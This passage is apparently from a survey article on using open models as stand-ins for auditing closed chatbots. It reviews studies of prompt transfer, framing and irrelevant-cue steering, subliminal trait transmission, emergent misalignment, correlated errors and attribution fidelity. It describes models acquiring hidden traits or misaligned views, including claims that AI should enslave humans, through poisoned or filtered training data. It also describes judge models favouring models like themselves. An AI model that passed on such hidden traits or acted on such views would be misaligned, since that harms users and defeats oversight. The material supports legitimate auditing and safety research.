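| Grade-school mathematics | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | 38.7% | 36.5% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| Competition mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B | 20.7% | 15.3% |
| Medical exam questions | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 40.2% | 38.0% |
| Medical exam questions | Llama-3.2-1B | 40.4% | 38.4% |

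Only one of the six losses is large, but a small loss doesn't prove that the prompt itself was helping. On competition mathematics, Qwen scored higher with OLMo's prompt than with any of seven standard prompting methods, and Llama scored slightly lower with it than with any of the seven, though scores varied by a few points between runs.

Moving a prompt to a different task reduced accuracy far more than moving it to a different model. With the prompt found for medical questions, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 14.2% for OLMo, 2.0% for Llama and 0.1% for Qwen. The prompt hurt all three models, perhaps because it encouraged a form of answer that doesn't suit arithmetic.

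Prompts that ask for something in plain words carry over better. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of ten system prompts that make a model's writing more varied and original. One prompt tells the model to pick another person with a stake in the matter and answer with that person's concerns in mind. The researchers then moved these sets between models. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the borrowed prompts produced 84–112% of the gains in diversity and novelty that prompts found on the recipient model did.

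The gains were less consistent on other recipients. On the small model Qwen3-1.7B, prompts borrowed from Llama or Mistral kept only 64–67% of the gain in diversity. Prompts found on Qwen3-1.7B raised diversity by 2.62 points on a five-point scale in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but by 1.28 points in Qwen3-32B. Those two models have similar names and sizes and come from the same family, and the same ten prompts had about twice the effect on one as on the other. (They do differ in architecture and in how the researchers compressed them.)

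These results conflict less than they seem to. GEPA tunes a prompt to correct one model's mistakes, and another model makes different mistakes. An instruction to take someone else's point of view describes the desired behavior, so any model that follows instructions can act on it. Chen, He and colleagues also averaged over ten prompts and 95 requests, while Chlenski and colleagues compared shifts item by item. Two models can respond similarly on average and still change different answers.

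### The same instruction in six commercial models

Closed commercial systems also agree in some ways and differ in others. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for help with quitting smoking. The questions came from twelve invented users, including a 16-year-old student and a 40-year-old lung doctor. Without a system prompt, every model named prescription medications less often to the teenagers than to the adults.

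The researchers then added a system prompt that told each model to give all users the same core facts, including the names of the medications. The gap between age groups narrowed in all six models, by 25 percentage points in Claude Haiku and 62 in GPT-5.5. Claude Haiku's gap narrowed less partly because it started at 32 points, compared with 67 for GPT-5.5.

The side effects differed in direction as well as size. Excluding questions about pregnancy, the prompt raised the average number of core facts per reply from 3.7 to 5.1 out of seven in Claude Sonnet but lowered it from 6.1 to 5.5 in Grok 4.3. Claude Sonnet's replies grew from 199 words to 350, while Grok's shrank from 622 to 296 and lost some of the health information explicitly requested in the prompt. An auditor who used Claude as a stand-in for Grok would have correctly predicted the narrower age gap but wrongly predicted more core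 facts and longer replies.

Models can also follow the same instruction in different ways. When the prompt told them not to recommend the drugs to pregnant users, Grok went from naming the drugs in 90% of its replies about pregnancy to naming them in 12%. The other five models kept naming the drugs but warned against taking them. A program that counts drug names would show a large difference between Grok and the others, although a spot-check found no reply from any of the models that recommended the drugs.

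### Direction and size

Wording that contains no instruction can also push many models the same way. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a choice in which option A is always safe and option B is fatal unless enough others choose it too. They worded the question in two ways, with essentially the same rules. One version began with the individual's survival. The other described the outcome for the group, including that everyone survives if most people choose B.

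Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second. The share rose in all 11 families, but by very different amounts:

| Family | Chose B, individual version | Chose B, group version | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Llama | 0% | 85% | 85 |
| Claude | 0% | 71% | 71 |
| GPT | 9% | 71% | 62 |
| Gemini | 0% | 38% | 38 |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 35% | 10 |

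DeepSeek's increase, from 15 of 60 trials to 21 of 60, was about 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Claude gave no valid answer in 80 of its 280 trials with the group version and chose B in the other 200, so its shift was as complete as Mistral's if only valid answers are counted. The experiment covers only one dilemma and two wordings, but an auditor who expected DeepSeek to respond like Mistral would have been wrong by 90 points.

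The most surprising evidence that directions carry over comes from cues that have nothing to do with the question. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, put a list of ten animals in front of a question such as whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. They tried 12,000 random lists and found that the log-odds were roughly a sum of small contributions, one for each animal in each position:

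log-odds ≈ β₀ + β₁(*s*₁) + β₂(*s*₂) + … + β₁₀(*s*₁₀)

Here *s*ᵢ is the animal in position *i*. Choosing animals whose contributions favored the same answer almost guaranteed that answer. Qwen2.5-32B almost always answered "no" after a list that included a snow leopard, a penguin and a red panda, and "yes" after one that included a wasp, a rat and a viper. Choosing among paraphrases of an irrelevant story, or among typing errors in it, also worked.

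Boix-Adsera and Tessler then took the two most extreme prompts for one model and checked whether they moved another model's answers in the same order. Among 16 models, most pairs kept the order, especially pairs from the same family. The result was significantly better than chance for lists of animals, and for some of the paraphrases and technical metadata. Such carry-over isn't unusual, since inputs designed to mislead one model often mislead others too. The two researchers suggest that different models may learn the same weak association between a cue and one of the answers. That would fit the stronger results for animals, since a wasp has more associations than a misplaced letter.

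Keeping the direction is an easy test to pass, however, because two unrelated models would do so half the time. Suppose that the effects of many prompts on two models follow a bell curve centered on zero, with correlation *r*. A standard formula then gives the chance that a given prompt moves both models the same way:

Pr(same direction) = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The prompt experiments of Chlenski and colleagues had an *r*² of 0.092, which makes *r* about 0.30 and the chance 60%. Even a correlation of 0.9 raises the chance to only 86%. So most pairs of models could keep the direction of an effect even when one model's numbers are nearly useless for predicting the other's.

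The direction of a change in behavior seems to carry over between models better than its size. Direction is most reliable when the prompt states the behavior in plain words and the auditor measures that behavior over many replies. It is least reliable for side effects and individual answers. A replay often has to rely on size, however, because rival candidate prompts often push behavior in the same direction. Prompts A and B both make the surrogate raise the political subject more often, so the auditor has to tell them apart by how much more often.

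### Traits that pass through training data

If a chatbot's political habit came from training, the auditor might try to reproduce it by training the surrogate in a similar way. Success can depend on which weights the two models started from, and outsiders rarely know this.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pick up a trait by training on number sequences written by a copy of itself that has the trait. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt describing a love of owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Before this training, the model named the owl as its favorite animal in 12% of its answers. Afterward, with no system prompt, it did so in more than 60%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to behave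 badly and had it write numbers. A copy of the original model trained on those numbers gave harmful answers about 10% of the time.

*Subliminal learning* is the transmission of a trait from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait. It usually failed when the two models were different. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed on its traits to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, but according to Cloud and colleagues, they started from the same weights.

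A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the first model its trait. The matrix *J* describes how the outputs on the training examples change when the weights change. Because of the trait, the first model's outputs differ from the original ones by about *J*Δ. A copy that starts at θ₀ and takes one small training step to match those outputs moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this direction and the original change is

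Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the copy never moves away from the trait, whatever the training examples are about. A model with other starting weights has a different matrix *J*′ and moves in the direction *J*′ᵀ*J*Δ, so the overlap isn't guaranteed to be positive. Cloud and colleagues confirmed this in small networks that recognize handwritten digits. A network learned to classify more than half of the digits correctly by imitating another network's irrelevant outputs on random noise, but only if both had started from the same weights.

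Two papers from 2026 found exceptions. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues started with an ordinary dataset of paired replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. They used one model to measure how much a system prompt, such as one describing a love of owls, raised the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. They kept only the pairs with the largest increase and trained models on them without the prompt. These models acquired the trait even when their architecture differed from that of the model used to select the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues also passed traits between different models through filtered training data, and paraphrasing every example did not stop the transfer.

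A plausible explanation is that these experiments used ordinary language, while Cloud and colleagues used numbers. Different models learn from much the same text, so they may share weak associations between a trait and a choice of words. Associations between owls and particular numbers seem to depend much more on the individual model. Boix-Adsera and Tessler compare their animal lists to subliminal learning because both combine many weak effects that point the same way.

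Shared starting weights matter most when an auditor builds a surrogate by training an open model on the target's answers. If both models started from the same weights, training could pass on habits that don't appear in the recorded answers, making the surrogate a better copy than the auditor would otherwise expect. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 are a possible case, since Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5. With an unrelated open model, the auditor should assume that most habits will carry over only if the recorded answers show them.

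### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow fault can also damage its behavior in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The resulting model gave some alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. When the user in the examples instead asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared, so the code alone didn't cause it.

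The rate of misaligned answers varied a lot between models. The same training data produced them about 5% of the time in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported stronger effects with other data, such as bad medical advice, which led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, though it was generally weaker in Gemma. Even models with about a billion parameters or fewer showed it, at rates of 8% to 9%.

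In this case, a surrogate can show an auditor that an explanation is possible, but not that it is true. Suppose a closed chatbot starts giving hostile answers and the auditor suspects faulty training data. If similar data has the same effect on an open model, the suspicion becomes more credible. But different data or a system prompt can produce much the same hostility. Comparing how often the two models give hostile answers doesn't help much either. Judging by GPT-4o and Qwen, a rate of 5% in the surrogate could correspond to 20% in the target even if the auditor had guessed the training data exactly.

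### Models that make the same mistakes

Two systems can also behave alike because they share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike in models from the same company or with the same architecture. They were also more alike in larger and more accurate models, even when these came from different companies.

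Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two accurate models must agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the observed rate of agreement, and *c*_exp is the rate expected from two models that have the same accuracies but make independent errors. For accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and questions with *k* options, it is

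*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is about 0.42. The published measure also uses the probabilities each model gives to the options, which contain more information than the chosen answers alone.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. An auditor who uses a language model to rate how well each candidate's replies match the target's should therefore check some of the ratings by hand.

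Shared errors make a surrogate better at predicting the target, but they don't help to identify the system prompt. Suppose a chatbot gives a false account of an election, and the surrogate gives the same account under a candidate prompt. Both models may have learned the falsehood from the same articles, so the match is weaker evidence for that prompt than it seems. Besides running the no-prompt control, the auditor should put the question to several unrelated models. If they all repeat the falsehood, the match is almost no evidence about the target's instructions.

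The table shows what carried over in each experiment. The last two rows compare how the same kind of training affected different models.

| What the researchers transferred | Between which models | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona effects (Zhou and colleagues) | Open models with 7–9 billion parameters | Not reported separately | Partly: median *Q*² of 0.47 |
| Changes in persona effects from training (Zhou and colleagues) | Seven pairs of the same models | Not reported separately | No: worse than a single gain in 40 of 42 transfers |
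| System prompts tuned for accuracy (Chlenski and colleagues) | 11 open and closed models | Mostly no: average change of −1.4% | No |
| Irrelevant prompts that raise test scores (Batorski and colleagues) | OLMo-3-7B to two smaller models | Mixed | No |
| Prompts for creative writing (Chen, He and colleagues) | Qwen, Llama and Mistral models | Yes | Mostly: 64–112% of the gains in diversity and novelty |
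| An instruction to give all users the same facts (Yousefi and colleagues) | Six commercial models | Yes for the age gap, no for side effects | No: the gap narrowed by 25 to 62 points |
| Individual or group framing (Wang and Zhang) | 11 model families | Yes, though DeepSeek's shift may be chance | No: 10 to 100 points |
| Irrelevant cues, such as lists of animals (Boix-Adsera and Tessler) | 16 open models | Yes for most pairs | Not reported |
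| Traits hidden in number sequences (Cloud and colleagues) | Models with the same or different starting weights | Yes with the same weights, usually no otherwise | Usually neither with different weights |
| Misalignment from insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Yes | No: about 20% and 5% |

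## Whether an open model can explain a closed model's answer

To find out why an open model gave a particular answer, an auditor can inspect its internal calculations, or delete parts of the input and see what changes. The resulting explanation may not apply to the closed model, even when both models give the same answer. In "Surrogate Fidelity", Chlenski and colleagues tested whether it does.

*Surrogate fidelity* is how well a measurement on the surrogate predicts the same measurement on the target. The researchers study it at three levels: prediction (which answer a model gives and how strongly it favors that answer), attribution (how much each part of the input contributed to the answer), and mechanism (the calculations inside the model). An auditor can measure prediction and attribution with log-probabilities alone. Studying mechanism requires weights, so the researchers could compare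 mechanisms only between open models.

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

Both API-level measurements start from the log-odds between two answers, such as "true" and "false". Because the unknown constant in the log-probabilities cancels, the log-odds equal the gap between the two tokens' raw scores. The model computes each score by combining its final internal state, a list of numbers *z*, with a fixed list *u* for that token:

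ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = *z* · *u*(true) − *z* · *u*(false) = *z* · *v*

where *v* is the difference between the two fixed lists. Two log-probabilities from an API therefore show how far the hidden state *z* lies along one direction, the one that separates "true" from "false". Models can also write "True" or "TRUE", so the researchers added up the probabilities of nine variants of each answer, which makes the last equality approximate.

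To measure attribution, the auditor deletes one segment *i* of the input, such as a sentence, and recomputes the log-odds:

*a*ᵢ = ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* without segment *i*)

A positive value means that the segment pushed the model toward "true".

Suppose a passage about a museum has three sentences and the question is whether entry is free. The target gives "true" a probability of 95% and the surrogate gives it 90%. Both assign the remaining probability to "false".

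| Input | Target's log-odds | Change | Surrogate's log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 2.9 | | 2.2 | |
| Without "The museum opened in 1931" | 2.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Without "The city pays its running costs" | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Without "Visitors have entered without charge since 2001" | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The two models give the same answer with similar confidence, but the target's answer depends mostly on the sentence about visitors, while the surrogate's depends mostly on the sentence about the city's money. An auditor who used the surrogate to explain the target's answer would point to the wrong sentence.

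*Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation, *r*², between the two models' log-odds across many questions. This example contributes one pair of numbers, 2.9 and 2.2. *Attribution fidelity* is the squared correlation between the changes in the two models' log-odds when each segment is deleted, taken across all the deleted segments. This example contributes three pairs, which on their own have an *r*² of about 0.02. Neither measure requires the numbers to be equal. If the target's log-odds were always twice the surrogate's, prediction fidelity would be 1.

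### Results for eleven models

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from four families. They ran five themselves (four sizes of Qwen 2.5, and Llama 3.1 8B) and used six through APIs. Three of those six were larger Llama models with public weights, so only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were closed.

The models answered questions from four benchmarks. BoolQ has 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two options fills a blank in a sentence. RACE is a reading exam with four options per question. In ANLI, which the researchers also used in their prompt experiments, the model judges whether a statement follows from a passage. The table gives the median over all 55 pairs of models. ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so the researchers used a generalization of *r*² for them, and those figures aren't directly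 comparable with the others.

| Benchmark | What they deleted | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ | Single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande | Sentences | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI (three levels of difficulty) | Sentences | 0.443–0.531 | 0.265–0.308 |
| RACE | Sentences | 0.791 | 0.334 |

Models agreed more on answers than on what the answers depended on. On BoolQ, attribution fidelity was much lower for single words than for sentences. An auditor would pair an open model with one behind an API, and for those pairs the BoolQ medians were a little lower, at 0.669 for prediction and 0.404 for attribution.

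To interpret the attribution fidelity of 0.451, the researchers estimated what two unrelated sets of attributions would score by shuffling one model's attributions. Shuffling them freely left no correlation. Shuffling them only among segments with the same role and position, in questions where each model had given the same answer, left a correlation of 0.175, because deleting the question moves almost any model away from its answer, whatever the question says. For passage sentences alone, the same restricted shuffle left 0.017, compared with an observed fidelity of 0.404, so nearly all of that agreement depends on what the sentences say.

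Fidelity also has a ceiling, because a commercial model doesn't return exactly the same log-probabilities each time. The researchers ran every model five times. GPT-4o's attributions correlated at 0.953 between runs, and GPT-4.1's at 0.958. The product of these two numbers, 0.913, is the highest fidelity this pair could reach, and every other pair has a higher ceiling. Random variation therefore explains very little of the gap between 0.451 and 1. It also doesn't explain the drop for single words, which was just as large between open models that gave identical results every time.

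Gemini gave identical results in all five repeat runs, but their correlation with results from about two months earlier was only 0.925. The model served under that name had apparently changed, so an auditor can't assume that a fidelity score will still hold a couple of months later.

### Agreement that comes from the answer

Prediction fidelity is high partly because BoolQ mixes questions whose answer is "true" with questions whose answer is "false". Two competent models give positive log-odds to most of the "true" questions and negative log-odds to most of the "false" ones. On a graph of one model's log-odds against the other's, the questions therefore form two distant clusters, and a line through both fits well even if the points within each cluster are scattered at random.

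Chlenski and colleagues checked this by analyzing each cluster separately. Among questions that both models correctly answered "true", median prediction fidelity was 0.214 and median attribution fidelity was 0.559. For "false", the figures were 0.197 and 0.508. This reversed the earlier order, with prediction fidelity higher in only two or three of the 55 pairs. Attribution fidelity persists within clusters because each attribution compares a question with a shortened version of itself, which cancels out the gap between the clusters.

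So the original result mostly reflects shared answers, and doesn't show that models share their confidence but not their reasons. Among questions both models get right, one model's log-odds barely predict how strongly the other favors the answer, while its attributions account for about half of the variation in the other's attributions. The researchers treat this comparison as a diagnostic because it selects questions by how the models did on them.

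Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Pairs of models that ranked high on it also ranked high on attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94. An auditor could use prediction fidelity to pick the best of several open models, then measure attribution fidelity to check whether that model is good enough.

### Why attention is a poor guide

An auditor who has the surrogate's weights might prefer to look inside it, usually at its *attention*, which determines how much information a model takes from each earlier token as it processes the next one. Across the ten pairs of open models on BoolQ, average attention agreed closely, with a median *r*² of 0.904, twice the figure for attributions. But one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions.

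This is partly because attention weights can't be negative, so they can't show whether a sentence pushed the answer toward "true" or "false". When the researchers ignored direction and considered only the size of each sentence's effect, average attention explained a modest share of the variation, 20% over all segments and 14% over passage sentences.

The equation for log-odds shows what is missing. If deleting a sentence changes the final state by Δ*z*, the attribution is approximately

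*a* = Δ*z* · *v* = |Δ*z*| × |*v*| × cos(Δ*z*, *v*)

The first factor is how far the state moves, and the cosine measures how much of that movement is along the direction that separates the answers. For passage sentences, open models agreed fairly well on the distance (*r*² of 0.599) and poorly on the cosine (0.137). A sentence that moves the state a long way in one model usually does so in another, but the movement may favor a different answer or neither answer. The distance still explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, about three times as much as attention did.

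Attention patterns probably agree so well across models because they depend mainly on the text. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) measured the total attention each token received in 67 open models. The correlation between one model's pattern and the average of the others was 0.87 on the same document, but 0.02 when the average was taken from a different document.

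Maiorca and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.635 between a token's attention and its influence on the output in a small Qwen model. This is compatible with the BoolQ result because they measured a token's total influence on all later predictions, without regard to direction. A token can have a lot of influence in that sense and none on the choice between "true" and "false". Influence was also distributed in much the same way in models without attention, so the pattern doesn't depend on attention.

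Chlenski and colleagues found that the internal signals requiring the most access agree best between models but reveal the least about what drives an answer, while deleting sentences through an API reveals more. They call this an *access-validity inversion*. Showing that two models attend to the same words is therefore weak evidence that they answer for the same reasons.

### When Qwen's explanation fits GPT-4o

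A surrogate can be very good on some questions even if its average doesn't show it. GPT-4o's best open surrogate was Qwen 2.5-14B, and the researchers looked for a way to tell in advance when it could be trusted. For each question, they calculated Qwen's *support*, the largest amount by which any one sentence in the passage favored Qwen's own answer. High support means Qwen's answer depends heavily on one sentence. Calculating support requires no access to GPT-4o.

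In the third of questions with the highest support, the sentence that most affected Qwen also most affected GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. On the high-support questions, picking a sentence at random would succeed 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would succeed 63% of the time. Much of Qwen's success therefore comes from questions where the key sentence is fairly obvious.

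The pattern held for the other models behind APIs, which Qwen matched 76–86% of the time on high-support questions and 43–53% of the time on the rest. Pairs of those models agreed about as often, at 78% and 49%. On this measure, Qwen was roughly as good a stand-in for a commercial model as another commercial model would be.

Qwen's confidence could not replace its support as a predictor of the match. Across the six API models, the median match was 57% on the third of questions where Qwen was most confident and 61% on the rest. A model can have high confidence in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence.

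The method works best on the answers that auditors least need explained. Qwen answered "true" to between 82% and 86% of the high-support questions, usually because one sentence in the passage states the answer. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage doesn't mention, which deleting sentences can't reveal. For "false" answers, the match was only 53–68% even with high support. The surrogate also can't explain mistakes it doesn't make. When only the target was wrong, the match on high-support questions was 40–49%, no better than on the other questions. It rose to 66–80% when Qwen made the same mistake.

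These experiments cover only tasks with a short list of possible answers. A chatbot that brings up politics in a cake recipe is writing freely, so an auditor has no obvious pair of answers whose log-odds to compute. The closed models tested are also several generations old, and all reveal log-probabilities, which many of the newest models hide.

### Explanations from cheaper models

Other researchers have used small models to explain large ones to save money, and their results look better. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) also deleted sentences one at a time, but they measured how much each deletion changed the probability of the large model's whole written response. The attributions of the large model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter model (*r*² of 0.88 and 0.77).

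Belonging to the same model family can't be the main reason the figures are so high. Chlenski and colleagues compared the same 8-billion-parameter Llama with three larger Llamas on BoolQ, and the median attribution fidelity was 0.450. The task is a more likely reason. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel had the small model score the target's own response, so the two models' answers could not differ. Their questions also tended to depend on a few sentences out of many, and when a response repeats a fact from one sentence, deleting that sentence should make the response less probable under almost any model. Qwen did well as a surrogate for GPT-4o under much the same conditions.

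Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, explained a model's answer by deleting random sets of words from the input about a thousand times and fitting a simple formula that predicts the answer from the remaining words. Explaining 50 inputs this way takes 50,000 queries, which cost more than $100 with GPT-4o. Formulas fitted to small open models had over 90% of the fidelity of formulas fitted to GPT-4o itself and cost up to 88% less.

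Fidelity has a different meaning here, which is how often the formula predicts the target's answer on altered inputs. An explanation with no content can still have high fidelity. Suppose that deleting words leaves the answer unchanged 85% of the time, and that GPT-4o's own formula is right 92% of the time. A formula that always predicts "no change" would be right 85% of the time without identifying a single important word, and its fidelity would be 92% of GPT-4o's (85/92).

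A test on a practical task is more informative. Liu, Yu and colleagues used explanations to decide which worked examples to cut from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its accuracy. Averaged over eight tasks, they could cut 46% of the examples at random, 55% using a small model's explanations, and 60% using GPT-4o's own. The small models' explanations therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement over random cutting that GPT-4o's did. The small models did better at finding examples planted to mislead GPT-4o. On one task, removing the examples they flagged restored GPT-4o's accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using its own explanations.

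Their safeguards are worth copying in an audit. Before relying on a small model, they compare its explanations with the target's own on up to 50 inputs. They then use it only for inputs on which both models give the same answer, and query the target directly for the rest. They also apply the method to free text by scoring how similar each new answer is to the original. This scoring doesn't need log-probabilities, so an auditor could try it on models that don't provide them.

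Without such checks, a surrogate's explanation may describe only the surrogate. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) takes text that a closed model wrote and computes the explanation on a smaller open model, with no further calls to the closed one. This is cheap, but the explanation uses nothing from the closed model except that text.

### The hypothesis that models converge

Better models may also be better surrogates, if a broader theory is right. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compare *representations*, the lists of numbers that models compute for their inputs, by measuring how much an item's nearest neighbors in one model's representation overlap with its nearest neighbors in another's. More capable vision models overlapped more with one another. Better language models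 also overlapped more with vision models when the language models were given captions and the vision models were given the matching pictures. They suggest that few representations work well for many tasks at once, and that larger models are more likely to find them.

The main dispute is over how to measure convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models share nothing. Larger models can represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which produces more similarity by chance. They can also have more layers, which gives researchers more pairs to compare when they report only the best match. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items in one model and recomputed the final score to see what chance would produce.

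After this correction, a standard measure of overall similarity no longer rose systematically with capability, and its correlation with language performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. They say this refines the hypothesis rather than refuting it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for picking the best layer can itself remove the trend, so overall convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

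Models may also be similar for reasons other than a shared picture of the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on the overall similarity measure and trained ones scored 0.612, so much of the resemblance seems to come from architecture. The paper also finds that trained models are most alike in how they process input, and that this likeness doesn't extend to the later steps that turn the input into a decision. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation.

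Even if the hypothesis is right, one model may not be able to explain another. Two models could represent the same passages as similar and still respond differently when a sentence is removed. Chlenski and colleagues studied ten pairs of open models and found that pairs with more similar representations had higher prediction fidelity but lower attribution fidelity.

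## Why different configurations can produce the same outputs

The errors described so far arise because the surrogate and the target are different models. Even if the surrogate gave the same answers as the target to every question, in the same proportions, an auditor could predict the target very well and still be wrong about how the company had set it up.

### Prompts that become weights

A configuration is *identifiable* if unlimited observations could single it out. It is not identifiable if some other configuration produces the same outputs with the same probabilities:

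P(*y* | *x*; θ, *s*, *e*) = P(*y* | *x*; θ′, *s*′, *e*′)

for every input *x* that the auditor can send. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, uses the same idea to ask whether tests can prove that a model has the values its developers intended. He calls the explanations that predict identical observations an *indistinguishability set*. More queries can help an auditor work out which set contains the truth, but not which member of the set is true.

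Developers have a routine way of creating such pairs. *Context distillation* trains a model to behave without a prompt as it used to behave with one. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, did this with a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. They kept the prompt *C* and the original weights θ₀ fixed, and adjusted a copy's weights θ to minimize

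KL(P(*X* | *C*; θ₀) ‖ P(*X*; θ))

over a large collection of text *X*. The divergence reaches zero when the copy, with no prompt, gives every text the probability that the original gives it with the prompt.

Training a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from giving it the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt gives 64 a very high probability of coming next. A model trained on the list doesn't start a new text with 64, although it continues the sequence once someone begins counting.

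The distilled copy did about as well as the prompted model on many tests, but not all. Contractors who compared the two preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. An auditor would need roughly 1,100 comparisons for a preference that slight to be two standard errors from an even split, and would also need the prompted original to compare against.

Later researchers repeated the exercise with other prompts. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) distilled the instructions for ten language tasks. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distilled system prompts for answering medical questions and classifying unsafe text. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) replaced the instruction "Let's think step by step" with small edits to a model's weights.

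| Task | Original model, no prompt | Original model with prompt | Changed model, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten language tasks (overlap with reference answers) | 9.0 | 43.4 | 34.7 |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B (accuracy) | 68.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Classifying unsafe text, Llama 3.1 8B (accuracy) | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| Problems with numerical answers (accuracy) | 40.8% | 59.0% | 59.1% |

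Only the last row is close to a tie. Snell and colleagues' model kept about three-quarters of the prompt's benefit, while the models in the middle rows did better than the prompt, perhaps because they trained on questions from the same datasets. Even two systems with the same average score may answer differently. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) uses the word "equivalent" only for a weight change that reproduces the prompt's effect itself. Real systems only approximate this, but they can come close enough that an audit with a realistic budget can't tell them apart.

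Adding the instruction to the edited model in the last row made no real difference (58.4%). So if an auditor adds a suspected instruction to a closed system and sees no change, the system may already behave as if it had that instruction. The cause could be an edit to the model or the same instruction in the system prompt, and the auditor can't tell which from this test.

### Retrieved text, filters and routing

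Other parts of the configuration can also substitute for one another. If a retrieval tool inserts the same document into every request, the model may receive exactly the tokens it would receive if the document were in the system prompt, in which case the outputs can't differ. A filter that replaces certain replies with a standard refusal produces the same text as a model trained to give that refusal to the same requests. And if a router sends a tenth of requests to a second model, a single model trained on the pooled replies could learn to produce both kinds of reply in the same proportions.

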